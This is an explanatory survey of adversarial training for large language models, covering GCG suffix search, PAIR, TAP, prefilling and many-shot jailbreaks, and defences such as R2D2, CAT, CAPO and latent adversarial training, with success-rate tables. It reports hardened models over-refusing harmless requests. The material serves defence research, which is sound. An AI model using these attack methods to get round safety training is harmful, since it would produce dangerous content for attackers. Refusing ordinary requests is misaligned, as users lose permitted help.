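# Adversarial training of large models: configuration, compute cost, reproducibility and transfer to unseen attacks

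## What adversarial training means for a large model

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model more robust to hostile inputs. During training, an algorithm searches for inputs on which the model fails, and an optimiser then adjusts the model's weights so that it behaves well on them. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers in the 2010s. Since 2023 they have tried it on large language models (LLMs), where the failure is usually a harmful answer, such as working malware or instructions for making a weapon.

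A chat model trained to refuse dangerous requests may decline to explain how to build a bomb, but comply when the user adds a short string of seemingly random text to the end of the same request. Its reply then opens by agreeing and goes on to give the instructions. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, found such strings by automatic search and used them to obtain 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna, an open chat model. The string goes in the user's message, which is the only part of the input the user controls. The software places every message inside a chat template, a fixed frame of system instructions and role markers.

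Researchers express such results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. A judge, often another language model, decides what counts as harmful. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark for attacks and defences, count a clear attempt at the harmful task as a success even if, say, the code that the model writes contains errors. A handful of attacks recur throughout the literature, and *MixAT* (2025) gives success rates for most of them on Llama3-8B, an open chat model from Meta, before any hardening:

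| Attack | How it looks for a working prompt | ASR on Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | No attack; the harmful request as written | 25.0% |
| GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) | Appends a suffix and swaps its tokens one at a time, guided by gradients; the method of Zou and colleagues | 47.5% |
| PAIR | A second language model rewrites the request, reads the target's reply and tries again | 67.5% |
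| TAP | Works like PAIR, but branches into several rewrites at each round and drops the weak ones | 47.5% |
| AutoDAN | A genetic algorithm breeds variants of jailbreak prompts | 22.5% |
| Best-of-N | Sends many randomly altered copies of the request until one works | – |

For 90% of the requests, at least one attack in the paper's set succeeded. The set also included paraphrases and human-written jailbreaks. AutoDAN succeeded slightly less often than asking directly. Ordinary safety training had left this model fairly resistant to direct requests but very vulnerable to a user willing to try several approaches. GCG requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and gradients (Robey, 2024, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*), while PAIR needs only ordinary queries.

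### The min-max objective

The first results came from image classifiers, which can name the wrong object when a picture is changed too slightly for a person to notice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a quick way to find such changes, the fast gradient sign method. It works out which direction of change in each pixel raises the loss (the number that measures how wrong the output is), then moves every pixel a small fixed amount in that direction. A network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the images they altered this way. When they trained on both clean and altered images, recomputing the altered ones at each step against the current weights, the error rate fell to 17.9%, though the remaining mistakes were still confident. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial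 Attacks*, replaced the single step with projected gradient descent, which takes several smaller steps and brings any change that leaves the permitted range back into it. Their best digit network stayed above 89% accuracy under the strongest attacks they ran. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy was 46%.

Mądry and colleagues also wrote down what such training tries to achieve. With *W* for the worst-case loss on a single example, their objective is:

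$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,W_{\theta}(x,y)\,\big], \qquad W_{\theta}(x,y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here *x* is an input and *y* its correct output, both drawn from the data distribution *D*. The perturbation set *S* contains every change δ that the attacker may make to the input; for images, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel change by at most a fixed amount. *L* is the loss of a model with weights θ on the altered input. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any δ in *S* can cause. The expectation E averages this worst-case loss over the data, and training searches for the weights that minimize the average, which is the outer minimum.

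Adversarial training alternates between an inner attack and an outer update. The inner attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts δ, the change to the input. A forward pass runs the input through the layers to produce an output and a loss, a backward pass computes how the loss responds to each number along the way, and the attack shifts δ accordingly. After some rounds, the outer update keeps δ fixed and uses one more forward and backward pass to change the weights. With models of several billion weights, the update often leaves most of them unchanged. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, trained only LoRA adapters, small matrices that sit alongside a model's layers while the original weights stay frozen. They also used 4-bit quantisation, which stores each weight at low numerical precision to save memory.

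If the formula's worst-case loss on an input is small enough, no perturbation in *S* fools the model on that input. This guarantee depends on finding the true maximum loss, and nobody has a practical way to ensure that for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around individual images, found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that no other gradient-based attacker would do much better. Their result is good evidence about their search method, but it doesn't prove that the attack found the maximum. The guarantee also covers only perturbations in *S*, so a model trained against small pixel changes may still fail on a rotated picture.

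### What changes with text

A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Tokens can't be changed slightly, as a pixel's brightness can, so the attacker has to search among whole strings. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix can take about 10<sup>90</sup> forms. GCG narrows the search by computing gradients as if tokens could change by degrees, then using them to shortlist promising replacements at each position. It tests a random sample from the shortlist with forward passes, keeps the best replacement and repeats. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) point out in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that an attack of this kind takes thousands of model evaluations, while an image attack may need a single gradient.

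An attack can also alter a model's embeddings instead of its input text. The model turns every token into an embedding, a list of numbers, before its main layers process it, and gradient steps can shift embeddings as easily as pixels. Xhonneux and colleagues let the attack move each token's embedding within a small radius. This takes far less compute than searching for adversarial text, but the altered embeddings generally match no text that a user could type, so researchers must test whether resistance to them also protects against typed prompts.

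Image researchers kept perturbations small because the altered picture was supposed to look normal to a person. Jain and colleagues argue that this reason doesn't apply to chat models, because nobody inspects the prompts and attackers can use as much of the context window as they like. They would limit the attacker's computing budget instead. This leaves *S* without a natural boundary, so whoever sets up a training run has to choose which kinds of change to include from a practically unlimited range, and that choice determines what the model trains on.

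The output differs too. A classifier picks from a short list of labels, and the attacker wins with any wrong one. A harmful request has any number of harmful answers and any number of acceptable ones, so attacks on LLMs usually aim at a target. Zou and colleagues aim for an opening sentence that agrees to the request, on the expectation that the model will carry on from there. Write ŷ for the harmful target text and *f* for the model. The inner attack that Xhonneux and colleagues describe is then

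$$\delta(x,\hat{y}) = \arg\min_{\delta'\in\mathcal{S}} L\big(f(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta')\big)$$

or in words, the permitted change that makes ŷ most probable. The outer update raises the probability of a refusal under that change and lowers the probability of ŷ, usually with a further term to preserve ordinary ability. Strictly speaking, this is no longer a min-max problem. In the original formula the attacker maximises the same loss that training minimises; here the attack and the update optimise different quantities. A low training loss therefore does not rule out a damaging perturbation, even inside *S*, and the guarantee that made the formula attractive for images does not carry over.

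The goal of the training has also changed. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, distinguish label invariance from output safety. An image classifier should keep the same label when the picture changes slightly, whereas a chat model should produce no harmful text for any prompt, even one whose meaning the attacker has changed. Mazeika and colleagues similarly describe adversarial training for LLMs as restricting the possible outputs instead of making the model's response smoother. Output safety is a much more demanding goal than the one Mądry and colleagues set, because it also covers ordinary sentences written without an optimiser. Hu and colleagues point out that a model may withstand an elaborate optimised string and still comply when a user puts the same request in the past tense or translates it into a language with little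 training data. They attribute this to a data set with too few kinds of request, since training finds the worst case close to each request in the set.

### Where adversarial training stops

People sometimes use the term "adversarial training" for several other practices that aim to reduce harmful answers. Ordinary refusal training gives a model harmful requests together with examples of good answers, or with human or automated preferences between answers, but no algorithm searches for the version of a request on which the model currently fails. Developers often add prompts from red-teamers, who are employed to attack the model by hand. This blurs the distinction somewhat, because red-teamers also search for failures, but they work slowly and rarely keep up with changes in the model's weights.

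A developer can also mix a fixed collection of attack prompts into the training data. Jain and colleagues did this with prompts written by human red-teamers. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to follow instructions, using harmful prompts for a fifth of the training samples and a refusal as the desired answer. The GCG attack then succeeded on 96% of harmful requests, the same rate as without the added prompts. When they started from a model that already followed instructions, the rate was 95%. The experiment doesn't establish that adversarial training fails, though many later papers cite it as an early failure. Even without an attack, the two models complied with 94% and 89% of harmful requests, so an attack had few refusals to overcome. The training data also contained no GCG suffixes. The experiment does show that training on a fixed set of attack prompts from another source can leave a model about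 as vulnerable as before.

Filters work outside the model. A perplexity filter, for example, measures how improbable a text is and blocks prompts that look like gibberish. In tests by Jain and colleagues on five open models, it stopped practically every prompt with a GCG suffix, but the stricter of its two versions also flagged about one in eleven ordinary instructions. A filter doesn't change the model's weights, so the model is still vulnerable when run without it. Mazeika and colleagues call such measures system-level defences and count adversarial training among the model-level ones. A success rate measured with a filter on applies to the whole system and may reveal very little about the model itself.

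A case between fixed prompts and live attacks is harder to classify. Suppose somebody runs GCG or PAIR against a model before training, saves the prompts that worked, and fine-tunes the model to refuse them without running the attack again. Xhonneux and colleagues would call this data augmentation, because nothing adapts to the model's worst case as it learns. *MixAT* counts prompts generated before training as static adversarial training. The objective lends some support to both views, because somebody did search for the inner maximum on the model being trained, but only once, at its starting weights. After a few hundred updates, the saved prompts still target those starting weights, and the current model may have weaknesses that nobody has looked for.

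It is more useful to call training on precomputed attacks "static adversarial training", provided the attack ran against the same checkpoint that was then trained. Training on prompts that nobody computed or selected against that checkpoint is data augmentation. This definition excludes the experiment by Jain and colleagues but clearly includes the method of Mazeika and colleagues, which keeps optimising a pool of attack prompts against the model's changing weights.

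Some recent procedures combine fixed prompts with attacks computed during training. Hu and colleagues use a diffusion language model, which can fill in a prompt to fit a given answer, to write 1,000 candidate prompts for each harmful behaviour. Before training begins, they test the candidates on the model they intend to harden and keep the 16 most effective for each behaviour, 1,600 in all. During training, an embedding attack starts from these fixed prompts and computes new perturbations against the current weights. The whole procedure therefore counts as adversarial training, but anyone reproducing it would need to know which part of the attack is fixed and which is recomputed.

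## Training against token-level attacks

The most direct way to apply adversarial training to a language model is to search for attack text during training and teach the model to refuse it. The main obstacle is the compute the search requires. Jain and colleagues estimate that GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more compute than attacks on image models.

### How GCG finds a suffix

GCG's target text *t* restates the request as well as agreeing to it: "Sure, here is", followed by the request's own words. The restatement matters. Zou and colleagues point out that an attack aimed only at the first word could succeed with a suffix that cancels the request and asks for a joke, which earns a "Sure" and nothing harmful. With *x* for the request plus its suffix, GCG looks for the suffix that minimises

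$$L(x) = -\log p(t \mid x)$$

where *p*(*t* | *x*) is the probability that the model continues *x* with the target. The published algorithm repeats four steps:

1. A backward pass computes, for each position in the suffix, how the loss would respond to each token in the vocabulary. To make this possible, the algorithm represents a token as a list of zeros with a single one at that token's place, and takes the gradient with respect to the list.
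2. At each position, the 256 tokens with the most promising gradients form a shortlist.
3. The algorithm makes 512 copies of the suffix and changes one token in each, choosing the position at random and the new token at random from that position's shortlist.
4. A forward pass measures the true loss of every copy, and the best copy becomes the new suffix.

The fourth step is necessary because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and swapping a token is a large one. This step uses nearly all the compute. A 20-token suffix over a vocabulary of 32,000 allows 640,000 single swaps. The shortlists reduce these to 5,120, and each round tests 512 of them. Over the standard 500 rounds, one search takes 256,000 forward evaluations.

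AutoPrompt, an older method, works almost identically to GCG but picks one position in advance and tries replacements only there. With the same number of evaluations, it made Vicuna-7B print an exact harmful string in 25% of cases, against 88% for GCG. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rates were 3% and 57%.

Mazeika and colleagues needed about 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, to produce a single GCG prompt for a model with 7 billion parameters. Because the attack was so slow, Jain and colleagues did not run it during training and used fixed, human-written prompts instead. These gave almost no protection to models that rarely refused harmful requests to begin with, and they concluded that adversarial training for language models was still an open problem. In the same year, Ge and colleagues generated new attack prompts during training, but only four times, according to Mazeika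 and colleagues.

### R2D2

Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which Mazeika and colleagues published with HarmBench, runs GCG throughout training but never runs a full search. It uses an idea from fast adversarial training on images, where researchers save computation by carrying perturbations over from one training step to the next.

R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 test cases, each a prompt with its own target text. At every training step it draws eight at random, improves each with five rounds of GCG against the current weights, updates the model on the improved prompts, and returns them to the pool. Running full searches for eight new prompts at each of 500 updates would take about 1,300 A100-hours, whereas the whole R2D2 run took 128 (16 hours on eight A100s).

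Saving compute this way weakens the attack. Each test case comes up about once every 22 updates on average, and the weights change in between. A test case that stays in the pool for the whole run receives about 110 rounds of GCG, compared with 500 in a standard search, and those rounds are spread over many versions of the model. R2D2 relies on each string remaining a good starting point for the next few rounds, which is plausible as long as the weights change slowly. To keep the strings diverse, it resets a random fifth of the pool every 50 updates.

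The update minimises a sum of three losses:

$$L_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{-\log\big(1-f_\theta(t\mid x)\big)}_{\text{away}} \;\underbrace{-\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x)}_{\text{toward}} \;+\; L_{\text{utility}}$$

Here *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*t* | *x*) is the probability that a model with weights θ answers the attack prompt *x* with the harmful target *t*, and *t*<sub>refusal</sub> is a fixed refusal. The away loss falls as the harmful target becomes less likely, and the toward loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely. The utility loss is the ordinary training loss on UltraChat, a collection of everyday chats. A reader can infer from the formula what would go wrong without each term, but only a training run could confirm it.

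Without the utility loss, a model could get a nearly perfect score by answering every prompt with the refusal. This term is also the model's only source of conversational ability, because R2D2 starts from Mistral 7B base, which has had no chat training. Even with it, the trained model still refuses some harmless requests.

Without the toward loss, any answer other than *t* would do, including one that agrees in different words and then gives the instructions. No other part of the training teaches the model to refuse. Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base without R2D2, complied with 83% of HarmBench's standard requests without any attack.

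The away loss looks the least necessary. A reply can't open with both the harmful target and the refusal, so their probabilities add up to at most one. If the refusal has a probability of 0.9, for example, the target has at most 0.1. The away loss therefore never exceeds the toward loss. It adds emphasis by pushing hardest on prompts where GCG has made the harmful target almost certain, and hardly at all where the target is already unlikely.

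### How R2D2 did on HarmBench

Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench because earlier papers had measured attacks in ways that made their results impossible to compare. For instance, the length of the reply given to the judge could change the success rate by up to 30%, so they fixed it at 512 tokens. The benchmark has 400 text requests. Half are standard requests, a quarter are contextual requests, which come with a supporting document, and a quarter ask for copyrighted text. The judge is a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B model, which agreed with human labels 93% of the time. For copyright requests, a program checks whether the reply reproduces the protected text. Because replies seldom do, attacks on even a nearly defenceless model succeed only about 70% of the time in the table below.

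| Attack | Zephyr 7B | Zephyr 7B + R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 65.8% | 14.2% | 0.8% |
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| GCG suffixes made on other models | 61.1% | 0.0% | 19.7% |
| AutoPrompt | 60.5% | 5.5% | 15.3% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| Stochastic few-shot | 62.0% | 43.5% | 4.3% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
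| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

R2D2 lowered the success rate of every attack and did better against GCG than any other model-level defence in the comparison, although later papers report conflicting scores for the same model. It helped much less against PAIR, TAP and stochastic few-shot, in which a language model writes the attack in ordinary prose. TAP's success rate fell by less than six percentage points. Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had trained with several rounds of manual red-teaming, was far more vulnerable to GCG than the R2D2 model but much harder to break with prose. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that training may need several different attacks.

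The table also shows that GCG did worse than no attack at all against the R2D2 model. The gap is widest on contextual requests, where plain requests succeeded 48% of the time, GCG succeeded 21% of the time, and suffixes made on other models never succeeded. On Zephyr, the same three rates were all between 82% and 90%. Most likely, R2D2 training taught the model to refuse when garbled text follows a request. Its GCG score would then be a poor measure of how reliably it recognises harmful requests. But this can't fully explain R2D2's effect, because the success rate of plain standard requests, which have no suffix, also fell from 83% to 1%.

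The R2D2 model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability. Mazeika and colleagues compare this with 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct and conclude that R2D2 training preserved general performance. But they used Zephyr as the baseline for robustness, so the two scores don't isolate the effect of R2D2 training on conversational ability.

### Training on short suffixes

R2D2 saves computation by running fewer rounds of GCG. Training on shorter suffixes also saves computation, because longer ones take more memory and time to optimise. However, attackers can still use longer suffixes, which tend to be more effective. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) claims that to defend against suffixes of length *M*, it is enough to train on suffixes whose length grows with the square root of *M*.

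They prove a version of this for a much simpler model, a single layer of linear attention. Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input, and linear attention omits the usual non-linear step. The prompt holds *N* worked examples of a linear regression problem, each a list of *d* numbers with the correct answer, followed by a new list whose answer the model must predict. The attacker adds *M* more examples after the first *N* and may shift the numbers in each by a limited distance to make the final prediction as wrong as possible.

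The proof needs several assumptions. Training starts from small weights of a particular form and continues for an infinite time. It minimises a simpler upper bound on the worst-case error, because the exact maximum is too hard to analyse. Both suffix lengths can grow at most in proportion to *N*, and the permitted shift is proportional to √*d*. A model trained on suffixes of length *M*<sub>train</sub> and attacked with suffixes of length *M*<sub>test</sub> then satisfies

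$$\text{error} \;\le\; O(d) + O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right) + O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

where *O*(·) means "at most proportional to". Only the last term involves the suffix lengths, and it depends on the ratio √*M*<sub>test</sub>/*M*<sub>train</sub>, raised to the fourth power. If the attacker's suffix becomes four times as long, doubling the training length keeps the bound where it was.

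The bound is very loose. In its exact form, it never falls below twice the total variance of the input numbers, while a model that always predicted zero would have an error of half that variance under any attack. The theorem therefore suggests how the two lengths trade off, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained model is any good. Its relevance to chat models also rests on an analogy. Fu and colleagues argue that replacing a blank token with an adversarial one resembles shifting an example by a fixed distance. They acknowledge that a jailbreak is meant to produce a particular harmful text, while the attacker in the theorem only wants a wrong answer.

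Fu and colleagues trained five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens. They updated only LoRA adapters, for 125 steps, with 8 attack prompts and 56 ordinary instructions in each batch. The loss combined a refusal term and a utility term, with no away loss. The models still became much more robust, which supports the view that R2D2 could work without one. They then attacked each model with suffixes of up to 120 tokens on 100 harmful requests. They sampled ten replies per request and counted the attack as successful if any reply was harmful, a stricter test than HarmBench's, which uses a single reply.

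Training on 20 tokens cut the success rate by at least 30% in every setting. An additional experiment on the larger Vicuna-13B shows the effect of length most clearly:

| GCG suffix length in the test | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 92% | 94% | 99% | 96% | 96% | 98% |
| Trained on 5 tokens | 11% | 19% | 30% | 53% | 67% | 68% |
| Trained on 20 tokens | 12% | 9% | 11% | 6% | 6% | 7% |

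Training on 5-token suffixes was not enough, but training on 20-token suffixes protected the model against suffixes six times as long. This is good evidence that short training suffixes can be enough in practice, but weaker evidence for the square-root rule. After 20-token training, the success rate didn't rise with suffix length, so the test never reached the length where protection begins to fail. Under the rule, a model trained on 20-token suffixes should be as vulnerable to a 640-token suffix as one trained on 5-token suffixes is to a 40-token suffix, but the longest suffix tested had 120 tokens.

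Fu and colleagues also report that the GCG success rate correlates with √*M*<sub>test</sub>/*M*<sub>train</sub> on all five main models, with coefficients above 0.7. But many other formulas that rise with attack length and fall with training length would probably correlate too, including the plain ratio of the two. The correlation is inconsistent for suffix attacks that the training did not use. On Llama-3-8B, it was 0.26 for BEAST, which builds its suffix by beam search, and zero for GCQ. Two other attacks almost never succeeded after training, so there was little variation in their success rates to correlate with anything.

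Training suffix length made little difference to attacks that don't use a suffix. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna-7B fell from 84% to 42% with 20-token training, and to 55% with 50-token training. On Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 71% to 25%, and longer suffixes again brought no improvement. DeepInception's success rate dropped to zero on both models, but it is an easier test because it uses a fixed role-play template, while PAIR rewrites its prompt after every refusal.

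Using shorter suffixes saves a modest amount of training time. Vicuna-7B took 13.8 hours to train with 20-token suffixes and 20.4 hours with 50-token ones. The trained models also gave somewhat worse answers to ordinary instructions. Fu and colleagues still consider them useful because they roughly matched or beat Davinci003, but that OpenAI model dates from 2022 and is a weak baseline for a chat model in 2025.

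### Discrete training in 2025 and 2026

Fu and colleagues showed that live token search is practical on models of this size if each search is small. During training, they ran GCG for 150 rounds with 64 candidates per round, or 9,600 evaluations per prompt, less than a twentieth of the standard search. They also compared their models with Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains a model's internal activations to break down when it starts to produce harmful text. With 20-token training, GCG succeeded on Mistral-7B in 6% to 11% of cases, depending on the suffix length, compared with 20% to 28% for the released Circuit Breakers model. On Llama-3-8B, the two defences performed about equally.

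Fu and colleagues note that many other researchers have moved the search from tokens to embeddings. Some newer training methods still use attack text. *MixAT* and the 2026 procedure by Hu and colleagues both combine it with embedding attacks.

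## Training against perturbed embeddings and activations

Perturbing embeddings takes much less compute than generating attack text, but training against perturbed embeddings is useful only if it also protects against prompts that a user can type. Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether it does with two methods, continuous adversarial training (CAT) and continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO).

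### One step of CAT

CAT trains on batches of 64 examples. Eight are harmful requests, each with a harmful target answer ŷ and the refusal *y*, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that". The other 56 are everyday chats from UltraChat.

The attack can shift the embedding of each token in a harmful request by a distance of up to ε, so the perturbation set is a small ball around each embedding. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε as a fraction of the average size of the model's embeddings: 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama2-7B, and 0.075 for Zephyr-7B. Unlike GCG, the attack adds no tokens to the request.

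The attack applies one rule ten times:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \delta^{t} + \alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} \log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta^{t})\big)$$

The attack applies the fast gradient sign method to embeddings instead of pixels, in small steps of size α. It follows the gradient ∇ toward the harmful target, whereas the image attack moved away from the correct answer. The search takes ten forward and ten backward passes per request, while R2D2's five rounds of GCG take 2,565 forward passes.

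The outer update keeps the shifts fixed and minimises

$$L_{\text{CAT}} = \underbrace{-\tfrac{1}{2}\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{toward}} \;+\; \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{away}} \;\underbrace{-\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)}_{\text{utility}}$$

where *x<sub>u</sub>* and *y<sub>u</sub>* are an ordinary prompt and its answer. The away loss differs from the one in R2D2, which levels off at zero once the harmful target is unlikely. CAT's version has no lower limit, so the optimiser can go on reducing it forever by making the target ever less probable. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried R2D2's version, but could not find a setting that left the model both robust and useful. Their own version had the opposite problem. In early runs the away loss dominated training, and models stopped answering harmless requests.

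They solved this with cut-offs that shrink a loss's gradient to a thousandth of its normal size once the loss falls below a threshold. The threshold for the away loss is −5 on most models, or a probability of about 0.7% for the harmful target. For the toward loss it is 0.5, or a probability of about 61% for the refusal. The inequality in the paper's printed formula is reversed, so copying it would weaken training on the requests where the attack still works.

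Finally, the optimiser updates the LoRA adapters, which CAT attaches to all the model's linear layers. A full run takes about 780 updates, each with a fresh attack.

### CAPO and its preference loss

CAPO replaces CAT's three losses with one. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes two answers to the same prompt and trains the model to favour the better one more strongly than a frozen copy of the starting model does. In CAPO the better answer is the refusal, the worse one is the harmful target, and the trained model sees the prompt under attack. With *f*<sub>0</sub> for the frozen copy, the loss on one request is

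$$\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2, \qquad h = \log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_0(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)}{f_0(\hat{y}\mid x)}$$

The quantity *h* is the log-odds of the refusal over the harmful target in the attacked model, minus the same log-odds in the original model without an attack. With β at 0.25, the loss is lowest when *h* equals 2, which makes the odds of the refusal about 7.4 times what they were in the original model. The frozen copy of the original model is given the clean prompt because attacking it as well made training unstable.

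The squared form comes from identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO. It penalises overshooting the target as well as falling short of it, so making the refusal ever more likely does not keep lowering the loss, and CAPO needs no cut-offs. Xhonneux and colleagues argue that the loss also keeps the model close to its original behaviour, which would explain why CAPO can do without utility data. This argument is incomplete because the loss does not cover harmless requests.

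Their tests on the two models they trained this way still support it. They wrote 40 harmless requests in the commanding style of HarmBench, such as "Tell me a story". Phi-3-Mini, a small model from Microsoft, answered 90% of them after CAPO and 65% after CAT. Google's Gemma-2B answered all of them after either method. However, both methods lowered Gemma's score for conversational ability on MT-Bench from 5.8 to 4.6.

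### From embeddings to typed prompts

In their main experiment, Xhonneux and colleagues attacked these models with GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. All three were new types of attack for the models, because training had never changed the words of a prompt. Attacks on text take a lot of compute, so the researchers used only 40 HarmBench requests, and each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points in the results.

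| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% |
| … with CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| … with CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 25% | 12.5% | 40% |
| … with CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% |
| … with CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% | 65% | 90% |
| … with CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | 75% | 60% | 87.5% |
| … with CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% |
| Llama2-7B | 42.5% | 10% | 0% |
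| … with CAT | 5% | 0% | 0% |

CAT also protected all five models against GCG. On Mistral-7B, GCG succeeded on 35 of the 40 requests before training and 7 afterwards. PAIR's successes on the same model fell only from 36 to 31, which could be chance, and CAT made no difference to PAIR's success on Phi-3-Mini.

Zephyr and Mistral are chat models built from the same base, but after CAT, PAIR succeeded 77.5% of the time on one and 10% on the other. Zephyr was trained with a larger radius, and its earlier chat training was different. Either difference could explain the gap, and the experiment doesn't separate them. Xhonneux and colleagues describe Phi-3-Mini trained with CAPO as robust to every attack they ran, but placing 64 examples of compliance before the request still worked on 17.5% of requests.

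In the same tests on the released R2D2 model, GCG and AutoDAN never succeeded, while PAIR succeeded on 60% of requests according to the paper's results table and 40% according to its text. Either way, the CAT version of Zephyr did much better against PAIR. It also answered almost all the harmless commands, compared with 42.5% for R2D2. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and it made the same distinction for a request about bombs. HarmBench's harmful requests are phrased as commands, so R2D2 had partly taught the model to refuse requests phrased that way. CAT also led Zephyr to refuse some harmless requests. When Zephyr received 5,700 exam questions through its chat template, it refused none before CAT and 217 after it, while the R2D2 model refused 308.

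Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether the perturbations mattered by training Gemma and Phi-3-Mini with the CAPO loss on unperturbed embeddings. GCG then succeeded on one fewer request against Gemma than before this training, and on one more against Phi-3-Mini. With this loss and these data, all the protection came from the perturbations.

A single strong step may be enough for the inner attack. When the attack on Gemma took one step as long as the perturbation radius, GCG's success rate fell from 70% to 7.5%, compared with 17.5% after ten-step training. Scores on exam-style benchmarks fell slightly more than with ten steps. The test covered only 40 requests and one model, so it doesn't show that one step is better than ten, but it does suggest that the inner attack can be useful without coming close to the worst case.

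Across several versions of Gemma, the loss under the embedding attack correlated with the loss under GCG, with a coefficient of 0.99. Xhonneux and colleagues conclude that the embedding attack can stand in for GCG, which takes more compute. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the p-value they report, 0.0075, fits a correlation of that size only if it comes from four models. They also found that an embedding attack without a radius broke every model they had trained, so CAT had made harmful answers harder to reach but had not removed the models' ability to produce them.

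### Latent adversarial training

An attack can also perturb activations deeper inside the model. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the residual stream and trains the model to behave well despite the perturbation. The idea is that later layers represent text more abstractly, so a small shift there may correspond to a change in meaning that no small shift in the embeddings could produce.

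Casper and colleagues (2024) used an untargeted form of LAT, partly against backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model's training data. Their attacker tries to make the desired answer as unlikely as possible. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced a targeted form, in which the attacker tries to make a particular harmful answer likely. An untargeted attacker can succeed by making the model produce gibberish, and training against gibberish doesn't necessarily teach the model to refuse. In the paper's comparison, untargeted LAT did about as well as the targeted form against some attacks and much worse against others.

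On Llama2-7B, the attack perturbed the residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. It used projected gradient descent to optimise all four perturbations jointly, with a separate size limit for each layer. Four evenly spaced layers were chosen as a rule of thumb after other choices had been tried. The attack perturbed only the prompt's token positions, because the attack and the model were optimised towards different answers.

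Sheshadri and colleagues added LAT to two other kinds of training. The first layer of the recipe is refusal training with a toward and an away loss on harmful requests that Mistral-7B had generated. To this they added embedding attacks like those in CAT, and then the latent attacks. They trained with three random seeds and had GPT-4o judge the answers. The success rates on Llama3-8B, with the standard error across seeds, were:

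| Attack | Original model | Refusal training only | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% ± 1.0 | 3.3% ± 1.0 |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% ± 1.6 | 6.8% ± 2.1 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% ± 0.4 | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% ± 1.2 | 0.9% ± 0.2 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% ± 0.9 | 0.0% |

In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. A many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests.

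Adding perturbations gives a consistent gain, but refusal training alone had already cut GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 3.9%. In the CAPO control, by contrast, training without perturbations achieved nothing. The two experiments used different losses, data and starting models, so what the perturbations contribute seems to depend on how good the refusal training is without them. The clearest evidence for perturbations comes from PAIR, because refusal training alone made that attack more successful and adding perturbations reversed the change.

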